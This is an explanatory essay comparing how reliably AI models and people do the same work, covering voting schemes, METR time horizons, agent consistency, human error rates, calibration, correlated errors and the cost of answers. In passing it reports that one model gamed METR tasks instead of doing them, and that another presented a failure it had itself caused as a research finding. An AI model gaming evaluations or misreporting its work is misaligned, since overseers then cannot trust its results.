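Isolating the steps isn't enough. Even at 99.9% accuracy, a million steps would produce about a thousand mistakes. So the system asked for several answers at each step and accepted the first that was three votes ahead of any other. If right answers have probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, a lead of *k* votes selects the right one with probability

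*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

With *p* = 99.9% and a lead of three, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, so the chance of completing the whole tower is 99.9%. With a lead of two, it would be about 35%.

This works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. In a trial on 10,000 random steps, gpt-4.1-mini never got the same step wrong in two separate runs. But in the full run, some steps were unusually error-prone, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The system also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such answers were more often wrong. This helped mainly by reducing the number of steps that the model repeatedly got wrong.

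The result shows that the model could apply a supplied strategy to a position it had never seen, with an error rate on the order of one in a thousand, but not that it could keep to the procedure by itself. The researchers supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step, though they note that models often suggest the same strategy when asked. An ordinary program kept the system to the procedure by carrying the position from one call to the next, counting the votes and throwing out suspicious answers. With a few more lines of code, that program could have solved the tower without any model.

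People rely on such arrangements too. A pharmacy where a second person checks each prescription can be far more reliable than either person alone. We wouldn't credit one pharmacist with the pharmacy's record, but we also shouldn't say that pharmacists can't follow a procedure just because each sometimes makes a mistake.

### The same problem with different details

A model that follows a procedure should also be able to apply it when the names and numbers in a problem change. In 2024 another Apple team, including several of the researchers who later ran the puzzle study, turned school word problems into templates and generated new versions. On this test, GSM-Symbolic, models scored lower when the numbers changed than when only the names did. They did much worse when the researchers added an irrelevant remark. For example, one problem about someone picking kiwis over three days included the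 remark that five of the kiwis were a bit smaller than average, and some models subtracted five from the total.

Changing the numbers can make the arithmetic harder, so a lower score doesn't by itself show that a model had memorised the original problem. The kiwi problem is better evidence because the right calculation stayed the same. But schoolchildren may also try to use every number in a problem, and the study didn't compare the models with people. It tested models from 2024, so its scores can't establish how current ones behave.

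In 2025 researchers at Arizona State University tested whether chain-of-thought reasoning is a "mirage" by training a small model from scratch, so that they knew what its training data contained. They taught it to transform short strings of letters, for instance by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet or by shifting the letters' positions. The model did very well on combinations and lengths like those in its training data. On new combinations, or on strings that were slightly longer or shorter, its accuracy fell to almost nothing, although it still wrote fluent steps. A little extra training on the new kind of problem restored its accuracy.

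A person who had learned to transform four letters could surely transform five. So the study shows that a model can learn to write the steps of a procedure without learning the procedure. But the small model had seen only these exercises, while commercial models have seen many procedures applied to problems of many lengths. The small model can suggest what to look for in commercial models, but it can't show whether they have learned something more general. Raju and Netrapalli tested this more directly. They numbered the discs randomly, which changed the puzzle's appearance, and the models still carried out the rule on short sequences.

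### New mathematics in 2026

These failures are hard to reconcile with what models did in mathematics in 2026. In May, OpenAI's general reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a geometry problem about how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine, the model solved it in one shot. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns how many edges one must follow to get from one corner of a many-dimensional solid to another. The same month, Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

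The last proof is about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Williams notes that this is probably more Lean code than people had ever written. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, points out that even after Lean has checked every step, someone must still check that the theorem in the code is the one mathematicians meant. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof of the classical conjecture the next day.

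These proofs rule out the simplest explanation of a model's success, that it retrieved a stored answer, because no such answer existed. Block's lookup machine could not have produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis unless its programmers had already proved it. The proofs also refute the claim that a model can only repeat conclusions found in its training text.

New proofs are weaker evidence against Kambhampati's idea of approximate retrieval, since a model might assemble them from old pieces. When Quanta Magazine asked him about the unit distance problem, he said "we are in wondrous times" but didn't change his view of how models work. Human mathematicians also build proofs from known techniques, so a defender of approximate retrieval would have to say which combinations of old pieces it can't produce. Without such a limit, the idea makes no predictions that wouldn't also follow if models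 reasoned.

A proof can also come from a process that nobody would call insight. A program that listed every possible Lean proof in order of length would eventually reach a proof of any theorem that has one, though an interesting theorem would take impossibly long. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes Alpöge's account, which suggests a process quite different from blind search. He guided the work from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might be combined, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He therefore deserves part of the credit, and the proof doesn't show what Claude would have done alone. The unit distance result is better evidence about an unaided model, if it really came in one attempt.

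Readers also can't easily study the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to see how it was found. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Lean can confirm that each step is valid, but it doesn't show why anyone would have thought of taking it.

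Lean rejects an invalid step, so whoever is writing the proof can replace it and go on. Errors then take time to fix but don't compound, much as voting kept them from compounding in the million-move tower. Without such corrections, if each of the 17 million lines had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance of a flawless proof would be about one in 24 million. The length of the proof therefore doesn't show that models can now carry out enormous procedures without a slip.

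For the same reason, a proof is little evidence of how often a model succeeds. It doesn't show how many attempts failed, and a checker can pick out one valid proof from any number of bad ones. Good mathematicians also make slips in arithmetic, so a model can consistently be able to prove a new theorem and yet lose track of the steps in a children's puzzle. But the theorem is little assurance that the model will get through a routine job of 200 unchecked steps without a mistake. If each step independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, nearly one job in five will still contain an error.

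## How reliable are models and people on the same work?

Two systems can both score 90% on an ordinary accuracy test and still need very different supervision. Suppose two programs handle refund requests. Program A gets every request in a foreign currency wrong, and those make up a tenth of the total. Program B has a one-in-ten chance of getting any request wrong, whatever it contains.

A manager who knows program A's weakness can send foreign-currency requests to a person and leave the rest to the program. That won't work with program B, because nothing about a request shows that B will get it wrong. But running B three times on each request and taking the majority decision would cut its errors from 10% to 2.8%, if its mistakes are independent. Rerunning A wouldn't help, because it would repeat the same mistakes.

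Researchers tell such cases apart by running a system several times on each task. They measure how often it succeeds in at least one of *k* runs (pass@*k*) and how often it succeeds in all *k* (pass^*k*). If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^*k* is *p*ᵏ.

| | One run | At least one success in 5 runs | Success in all 5 runs | Success in all 10 runs |
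|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A (always fails the same tenth) | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Program B (fails any task one time in ten) | 90% | 99.999% | 59% | 35% |

A mathematician with a proof checker can discard a model's failed attempts and needs only one success, but a bank that gives each customer one answer needs the model to be right every time.

Real models fall between A and B. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, runs each model six times on every task. On software tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and varied on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of succeeding on each run of the variable tasks, it would succeed at least once in six runs on 66% of all the tasks, and every time on 34%. A model with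 a 50% chance on every task would have the same accuracy, but it would succeed at least once on 98% of the tasks and every time on 2%.

### Consistency and the other parts of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took their idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They divided it into four dimensions: consistency over repeated runs, robustness to faults and rewording, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning limited harm when something goes wrong. They tested agents, models that can use tools and act over many steps.

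The team ran 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent deals with airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

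They measured whether an agent gets the same result each time with

*C* = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p*ₜ − 1)²,

where *T* is the number of tasks and *p*ₜ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds on task *t*. For program B, *p* is 0.9 on every task, so *C* is 0.8² = 0.64. This means that two runs of B would have the same outcome 82% of the time. If *p* were 0.5, *C* would be zero. Program A scores 1, because it always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, and (2 × 0 − 1)² is also 1. So a program that failed at everything would be perfectly consistent.

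With only five runs, the formula also overstates the consistency of erratic systems. A system that succeeds half the time on every task will often get the same result in four or five runs by luck, and would score 0.2 on average instead of zero. Program B would average about 0.71. An earlier preprint of the study miscalculated this measure, according to the version in the 2026 conference proceedings, so the consistency scores in the two versions shouldn't be compared.

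Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months in which the models came out, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost nil on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended. Agents often failed tasks they had solved in earlier runs. They tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run, but in a different order.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so their answers vary more between runs. But a weak model also gets a perfect consistency score on every task it always fails, which could produce the same pattern.

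To test robustness, the researchers made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, and separately changed details such as the format of dates. Most models performed well in both tests. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning hurt some models' performance more than others'. On the customer-service tasks, newer models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. A language model judged the violations, so that result depends on that model's reliability.

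The study tested no people, so it can't show whether a travel agent given the same 26 requests five times would be more consistent than GPT-5.5, or less affected by a change of wording. Where possible, the team switched off random token selection, so AI agents in everyday use may vary more than these did.

### How long a task a model can finish

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, combines a model's success rate with the length of the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It doesn't measure how long the model itself works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

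METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program marks each attempt. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded. It then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the logarithm of this length, and finds the lengths where the curve crosses 50% and 80%. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that human times were missing or invalid for 29% of the 228 tasks, so METR used an expert's estimate for those.

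Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the horizons in METR's data file as of October 2026. The last column below is the 80% horizon divided by the 50% horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 0.23 |
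| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 0.18 |

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that with longer tasks added, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

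The individual figures are less certain than the trend. Only five of the 228 tasks in the older suite take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements beyond that length are unreliable. For Opus 4.6, the 95% interval for the 50% horizon runs from about 5 to 61 hours. METR first put that horizon at 14.5 hours, then corrected a modelling mistake that had raised some recent results. The correction lowered them by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

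Cheating can affect the results even more. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol gamed some tasks instead of doing them. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures a sound measurement.

### The half-life of an agent

The table shows a large drop between doing a task half the time and doing it four times in five. To explain this drop, the philosopher Toby Ord borrowed a model from radioactive decay in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), published by the research group Forethought. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of a task, measured in human time, and cannot recover from a failure. Its chance of success then halves each time the task grows by a fixed amount, its half-life *h*:

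*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

The 50% horizon is *h*. The 80% horizon is *h* × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32*h*, because an agent that completes a stretch of work 80% of the time completes three such stretches in a row about half the time. On this model, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of *h*.

All the ratios in the table are below 0.32. If Opus 4.6 had a constant failure rate and a half-life of 12 hours, it would fail on 6.5% of 70-minute tasks. The reported failure rate is 20%, about three times as high. With a constant rate, the 50% horizon would also imply 80% success on tasks of almost four hours, but METR's type of curve gives about 66%. A low ratio therefore means that the model is less reliable on short tasks than its 50% horizon suggests, though it does better on very long tasks than a constant rate would predict.

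Gus Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts whose risk of failure changes with age:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/λ)^κ).

The scale λ sets how long the tasks can be, and κ determines how the failure rate changes as a task goes on. The rate is constant if κ is 1, rises if κ is greater and falls if it is smaller. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for METR's human testers. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted this evidence and gave up the assumption of a constant rate. A κ of 0.6 implies a ratio of 0.15 between the two horizons, close to most of the ratios in the table, and a κ of 0.37 implies 0.05. Opus 4.6 has a ratio of 0.10, between those of the typical model and the testers, but its intervals are wide enough that its true ratio could be similar to the other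 models'.

Hamilton and Ord suspect that people are better than models at correcting their own mistakes as they go. This is plausible, but METR's success rates don't show when an attempt went wrong. Hamilton inferred the changing failure rate by comparing tasks of different lengths, and a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve.

If an agent had a half-life of ten hours on half of its tasks and one hour on the other half, and could not recover from mistakes on either, it would succeed on 72% of one-hour tasks. A constant failure rate would predict 4% success on ten-hour tasks, but the agent would succeed on 25%, nearly all of them from the easier half. The failure rate seems to fall over time because the attempts that have not yet failed are mostly at easier tasks. GPT-5 got a third of the tasks in METR's suite right every time and a third wrong every time, which suggests that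 the suite contains such a mixture.

The time a task takes people is also an imperfect guide to how difficult it is for a model. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks became only slightly harder for models as their length rose from 2 to 30 minutes, and much harder beyond that. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

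The choice of curve matters most for the high success rates that users want. If we fit each curve to the figures for Opus 4.6, the 99% horizon is about 10 minutes with a constant failure rate, 19 seconds with METR's curve and 7 seconds with a Weibull curve. Hamilton found that METR's curve and the Weibull curve fit the available data about equally well, and estimated that telling them apart at very low failure rates could take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. METR declines to publish 99% horizons for similar reasons.

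### How often the human testers failed

METR's testers have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But in the data that Ord examined in 2025, they completed only about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. If their failure rate were constant, they would have completed 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%.

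By this measure Opus 4.6, which completes about half of the 12-hour tasks, outperforms the professionals who set the times. The comparison is rough because METR has since enlarged the suite, and because it asked the testers to work as quickly as possible on projects they didn't know. Some testers may have failed because they chose to give up. METR compares its testers to new hires or freelancers rather than to people who already know a codebase.

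The human curve also combines people of different ability. Ord points out that even if each person had a constant failure rate, the group would appear to have a falling one, because the better testers succeed on more of the long tasks. A model's six runs are all by the same model, while the human attempts at a task, typically about four, are by different people. So the difference between 0.37 and 0.6 may partly come from comparing a group of people with a single model.

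The human curve probably understates how reliable experienced engineers are on short tasks in their own jobs. Its 80% horizon is about four minutes, which would mean they fail one in five tasks of that length. The curve is probably wrong at the short end, or the testing conditions caused many of the failures. The data do show that many competent people fail at long tasks when they have no colleagues, context or second attempt.

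### Slips in ordinary professional work

Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear plants have to estimate how often operators make mistakes. The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), by Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann, estimates that an operator who ticks off the steps of a short written procedure will skip any given step about once in 1,000 times. The rate rises to once in 100 for a long procedure with no boxes to tick, and to once in 20 when the operator should use the written procedure but doesn't. Many of these estimates rest on expert judgement, and most have a margin of error of at least a factor of three in either direction.

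HEART, a method that the British engineer J. C. Williams proposed in 1986, covers a wider range of work. It starts from an error rate of 0.04% for a familiar, well-designed and highly practised routine, and 16% for a complex task that needs a high level of understanding and skill. An assessor then multiplies these rates to account for bad conditions, by up to 17 for unfamiliarity with a rare but important situation and by up to 11 for a shortage of time.

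Direct observation gives similar figures for routine work. Elizabeth Flynn, Kenneth Barker and Brian Carnahan (2003) checked 4,481 prescriptions at 50 American pharmacies and found 77 errors (1.7%), five of which they judged clinically important. Accuracy ranged from 87% to 100% across pharmacies.

A professional's slip rate can vary several hundredfold with the task and the conditions, so no single number describes human reliability. In the million-move Tower of Hanoi, gpt-4.1-mini got individual moves wrong about as often as Swain and Guttmann's operator skips a step on a short checklist. But the model was given a strategy and started fresh at every move. The operator works in a plant where alarms, supervisors and time to correct mistakes keep many slips from having consequences.

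### Experts who disagree with themselves

Most people would recognise a slip as a mistake, but on harder questions trained people often disagree about the right answer. Joann Elmore and colleagues (2015) gave breast biopsies to 115 American pathologists and compared their diagnoses with those of an expert panel. The pathologists agreed with the panel on 75% of readings overall, and on 96% for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous.

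Part of this disagreement occurs within a single person. Sara Jackson and colleagues (2017) had 49 pathologists read the same slides twice, at least nine months apart so that they were unlikely to remember them. The pathologists repeated their first diagnosis for 92% of the slides they had called invasive cancer and 53% of those they had called atypia. Rereading a slide is the human counterpart of running a model twice, but these numbers aren't directly comparable with an agent's consistency, because the pathologists chose among four diagnoses and the agents could only succeed or fail.

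When researchers asked software developers on two separate days how long the same task would take, their estimates differed by 71% on average, according to *Noise*, a 2016 article by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues. People, like models, can therefore give different answers to the same question on different days. But people can also be consistently wrong. On Studdiford and Lupyan's everyday problems, people who gave a wrong answer tended to repeat it in the same session.

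Few studies have both people and models repeat identical work. METR's data come closest, but they don't separate differences between testers from each tester's own slips. A direct comparison would have the same professionals redo the same tasks after a long gap, and would score people and models with the same formula.

### Judgement without a checker

A program can check whether code runs, but not whether a research idea is worth a year's work. For questions like the second, researchers have to compare a model's answers with those of experts, who disagree among themselves.

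In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. For each question, four researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The team estimated agreement by comparing one pair's preferences with the other's. Agreement was 53% before the discussions, little better than chance. Afterwards, it was 68% for preferences about which the researchers were strongly confident. Some of the original disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal.

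The final test contains 92 comparisons in which a confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time. The team estimates that another researcher would do so 77% of the time. This estimate uses a randomly chosen score for each proposal from the opposing pair, so the two scores in a comparison could come from different people. In the 50 of the 92 comparisons where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

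Each model's margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 did better on 74 comparisons between proposals that answered different questions, agreeing with the researchers on 69% of them. If those 74 are part of the 92, it agreed with the researchers on only about four of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues have some evidence that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answers the question it was given.

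Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance at judging research, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. The test had too few comparisons to rank the models, but its results don't suggest that models that do well on those general tests also judge research well.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a proper chance. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote very little and couldn't search the web. The test also rewards agreement with experts, who may be wrong. It will take years to learn which proposals would have led to useful research, and nobody will carry out most of them.

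Other tests gave similar results. In METR's November update, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models such as Opus 5.5 had still improved, from clearly below METR's bar a year earlier to borderline above it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its index of general capability.

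### Knowing when an answer is likely to be wrong

An unreliable worker is much easier to use if they can say which of their answers are doubtful. A worker is calibrated if their stated confidence matches their success rate, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Program A would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 90% confidence on every refund request, but those reports wouldn't help anyone find the foreign-currency mistakes. It would also need to give higher confidence to its successes than to its failures, an ability Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination.

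The Brier score reflects both. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where 1 stands for success and 0 for failure. If program A always reports 90% confidence, its score is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. If it reports 100% on the requests it gets right and 0% on foreign currencies, its score is zero, the best possible, although it makes as many mistakes as before.

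Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude. Discrimination generally improved on the customer-service tasks, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. So an agent may report a realistic average level of confidence without identifying the tasks it got wrong.

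Training can also damage calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model's answers to multiple-choice questions before and after the training that made it a useful assistant. The probabilities it gave to its answers matched its success rate closely before that training, but much less closely afterwards.

People's calibration depends heavily on the work they do. In a 1977 study by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler, weather forecasters' stated chances of rain closely matched how often it rained. Forecasters give a number every day and soon find out whether they were right. Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead (1981) studied doctors who examined patients with coughs. When the doctors put the chance of pneumonia at nearly 90%, only about a fifth of the patients had it. The doctors may have erred on the side of caution, since missing pneumonia is worse than ordering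 an unnecessary X-ray, but their estimates would have badly misled a patient who took them literally.

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Trent Cash and colleagues (2025) asked people and models to predict their scores on the same tasks beforehand and estimate them afterwards. Both tended to be overconfident. In a task identifying hand-drawn sketches, people lowered their estimates after doing badly. A Gemini model predicted it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, got fewer than one right on average, and then estimated that it had got about 14. Newer models may do better, but this result shows why a fair test has to measure confidence after the work as well as before it.

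A well-calibrated model can still mislead its users if its answers don't express its uncertainty. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

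### Why a second opinion may not help

When a single answer isn't reliable enough, we can ask several advisers and take the majority answer. If three advisers are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if all three get the same 5% of questions wrong and their other errors are independent, the majority will be wrong 5.8% of the time, even though each adviser's error rate is still 10%. Adding a hundred more advisers of the same kind would not bring the majority's error rate below 5%.

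Shared mistakes also make agreement between advisers weaker evidence that they are right. Two advisers would both be wrong on 1% of questions if their errors were independent, but on 5.3% with these shared errors.

Different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing among the wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when their designs and makers differed. A second opinion from a rival company's model therefore gives less protection against error than one might expect.

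Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models marking other models' work gave higher scores to those whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for how capable those models were. Such a judge is most likely to miss the errors it would have made itself.

People working independently also make the same mistakes. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers wrote separate programs from the same specification. Across a million test cases, several programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, because some parts of the problem were harder for everyone.

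Nuclear engineers allow for this when they calculate the value of a second check. Swain and Guttmann's handbook has a formula for two people whose work is closely connected, such as colleagues checking each other's work side by side. If the second person would fail with probability *N* when working independently, that probability rises to (1 + *N*)/2 once the first has failed. If *N* is 1%, the second person would miss about half of the first one's errors instead of one in a hundred.

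A person can be a better check on a model than another model is, because people and models often find different problems hard. In the grid puzzles that LeGris and colleagues studied, the models were much more like one another than like people in which puzzles they found hard. But this advantage can disappear if the person sees the model's answer first. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were correct 82% of the time when the suggested rating was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

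## What does an answer cost, counting the wrong ones?

A cheap answer becomes expensive if it is wrong and someone acts on it. To compare a model with a person or a calculator, we can work out what an answer from each costs on average over many similar tasks:

expected cost = price of the attempt + price of checking + (chance of an uncaught error × the loss it causes).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an answer from a model costs $0.05 and is wrong 5% of the time, while an answer from a person costs $20 and is wrong 2% of the time. Nobody checks the answers. If a mistake costs *L* dollars, the expected cost per answer is 0.05 + 0.05*L* for the model and 20 + 0.02*L* for the person. These are equal when 0.03*L* = 19.95, which means a mistake costs $665. The model is the better choice when a mistake costs less than that, even though it makes two and a half times as many mistakes, and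 the person is better when a mistake costs more.

If the task is a bare sum, a pocket calculator beats both the model and the person at any stakes, because it costs almost nothing to use and is exact within its range. It can't do broader tasks, but it can do the arithmetic in them. In the ORCA benchmark of everyday calculations, rounding and faulty arithmetic made up 68% of the models' mistakes. If that share held for the model in our example, and a calculator removed all of those mistakes, the model's error rate would fall from 5% to 1.6%. The model would then be cheaper and more accurate than the person, and so the better choice at any stakes.

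The cost of using a person also includes finding one who is good enough. In earlier research on recognising autism from home videos, only 102 of 1,107 online workers passed the screening. A program using those workers' descriptions of the children's behaviour classified 92% to 98% of the children correctly. Azizian, Honarmand and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLM vs. Human-Measured Features for AI Predictions of Autism*, gave the same 50 videos to Google's Gemini models, and the best reached 89.6% accuracy. Comparing that model's price with the pay of one qualified worker leaves out the cost of screening about ten others.

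### Paying someone to check

Now suppose a reviewer charges $5 and catches 90% of mistakes, regardless of their source. The table gives the expected cost at three levels of loss, excluding the cost of correcting the mistakes the reviewer finds.

| | A mistake costs $10 | A mistake costs $1,000 | A mistake costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | $0.55 | $50.05 | $500.05 |
| Person alone | $20.20 | $40.00 | $220.00 |
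| Model and reviewer | $5.10 | $10.05 | $55.05 |
| Person and reviewer | $25.02 | $27.00 | $45.00 |

Using the model alone is cheapest when a mistake costs less than about $111. From there up to $6,650, it is cheapest to have a reviewer check the model's work. Above $6,650, it is cheapest to have a reviewer check a person's work, so a person working alone is never the cheapest option.

These results depend on a cheap and observant reviewer. The radiologists who saw a wrong rating before judging a mammogram did much worse than the reviewer assumed in those figures. In professional work, checking also costs far more than the model does. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experienced professionals to set tasks from their own jobs, such as writing a legal brief or an engineering plan. On average, a task took an expert almost seven hours, and that time was worth about $361.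 GPT-5 cost under a dollar per task, and graders judged its work at least as good as the expert's about 39% of the time.

Before counting review, GPT-5 was several hundred times cheaper than an expert. But an expert took nearly two hours to review a piece of work, which cost about $86. If the expert reviews GPT-5's attempt and does the task from scratch, for $361, in the 61% of cases where the attempt isn't good enough, the expected cost is roughly 1 + 86 + 0.61 × 361, or $307. That is about 15% less than having the expert do every task from scratch.

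The same calculation shows how little checking must cost for a weak model to be worth trying. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Its 240 projects were worth $144,000, an average of $600 each, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in 2026 the model Fable 5 did work at least as good as the professional's on 15.8% of the projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent at the benchmark's release. A client who tries Fable 5 first, and hires a freelancer when it fails, avoids paying the freelancer on 15.8% of projects. That saves an average of about $95 per project, so the client comes out ahead only if running the agent and inspecting its work cost less than that.

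Work that is mostly right may save less than one would expect. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models regular tasks from their research group and marked the results by the standards they apply to staff. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The group would have rejected or sent back their work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

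When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A reviewer who read only the conclusions might have believed it, since finding the real cause meant checking the experiment's setup. On the other hand, Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. They have since partly automated it in their daily work.

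### When a program can recognise the right answer

Even a model that is usually wrong can provide right answers at low cost if a program can check them almost for free. If a model succeeds on only 10% of attempts, independently each time, a user who keeps asking until the checker accepts an answer will need 1/0.1 = 10 attempts on average. At $0.05 an attempt and a cent for each check, the right answer costs about $0.60. The chance of needing more than 44 attempts is about 1%. A model that was right 90% of the time would reduce the average cost to about seven cents, but that saving hardly matters if the answer is worth $100.

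This argument has two conditions. The first is that the model does not keep failing on the same problems, as program A did on refunds in foreign currencies. If it does, the user will keep paying until they give up.

Second, the checker must hardly ever accept a wrong answer. Suppose it accepts 1% of wrong answers. If the model is right 90% of the time, only about one accepted answer in 900 is wrong. If the model is right 10% of the time, it gives nine wrong answers for every right one, and about 8% of accepted answers are wrong. So a model's reliability matters little with a proof checker, but it can matter a great deal with an incomplete set of software tests.

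According to the industry analysts Signal65, $100 buys 41 correctly completed tasks from Fable 5.1, 74 from Claude Opus 5 and 1,295 from Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model. If the buyer has a good checker, the small model is a bargain for any task it can do at all. Without one, its wrong answers stay mixed in with the right ones, and the price per correct answer doesn't include the harm done by the wrong ones.

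Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. Easy checking would help produce this gap in two ways. Users can discard failed attempts, as in the example, and developers can use the same checker for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning has driven recent gains in programming and mathematics, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

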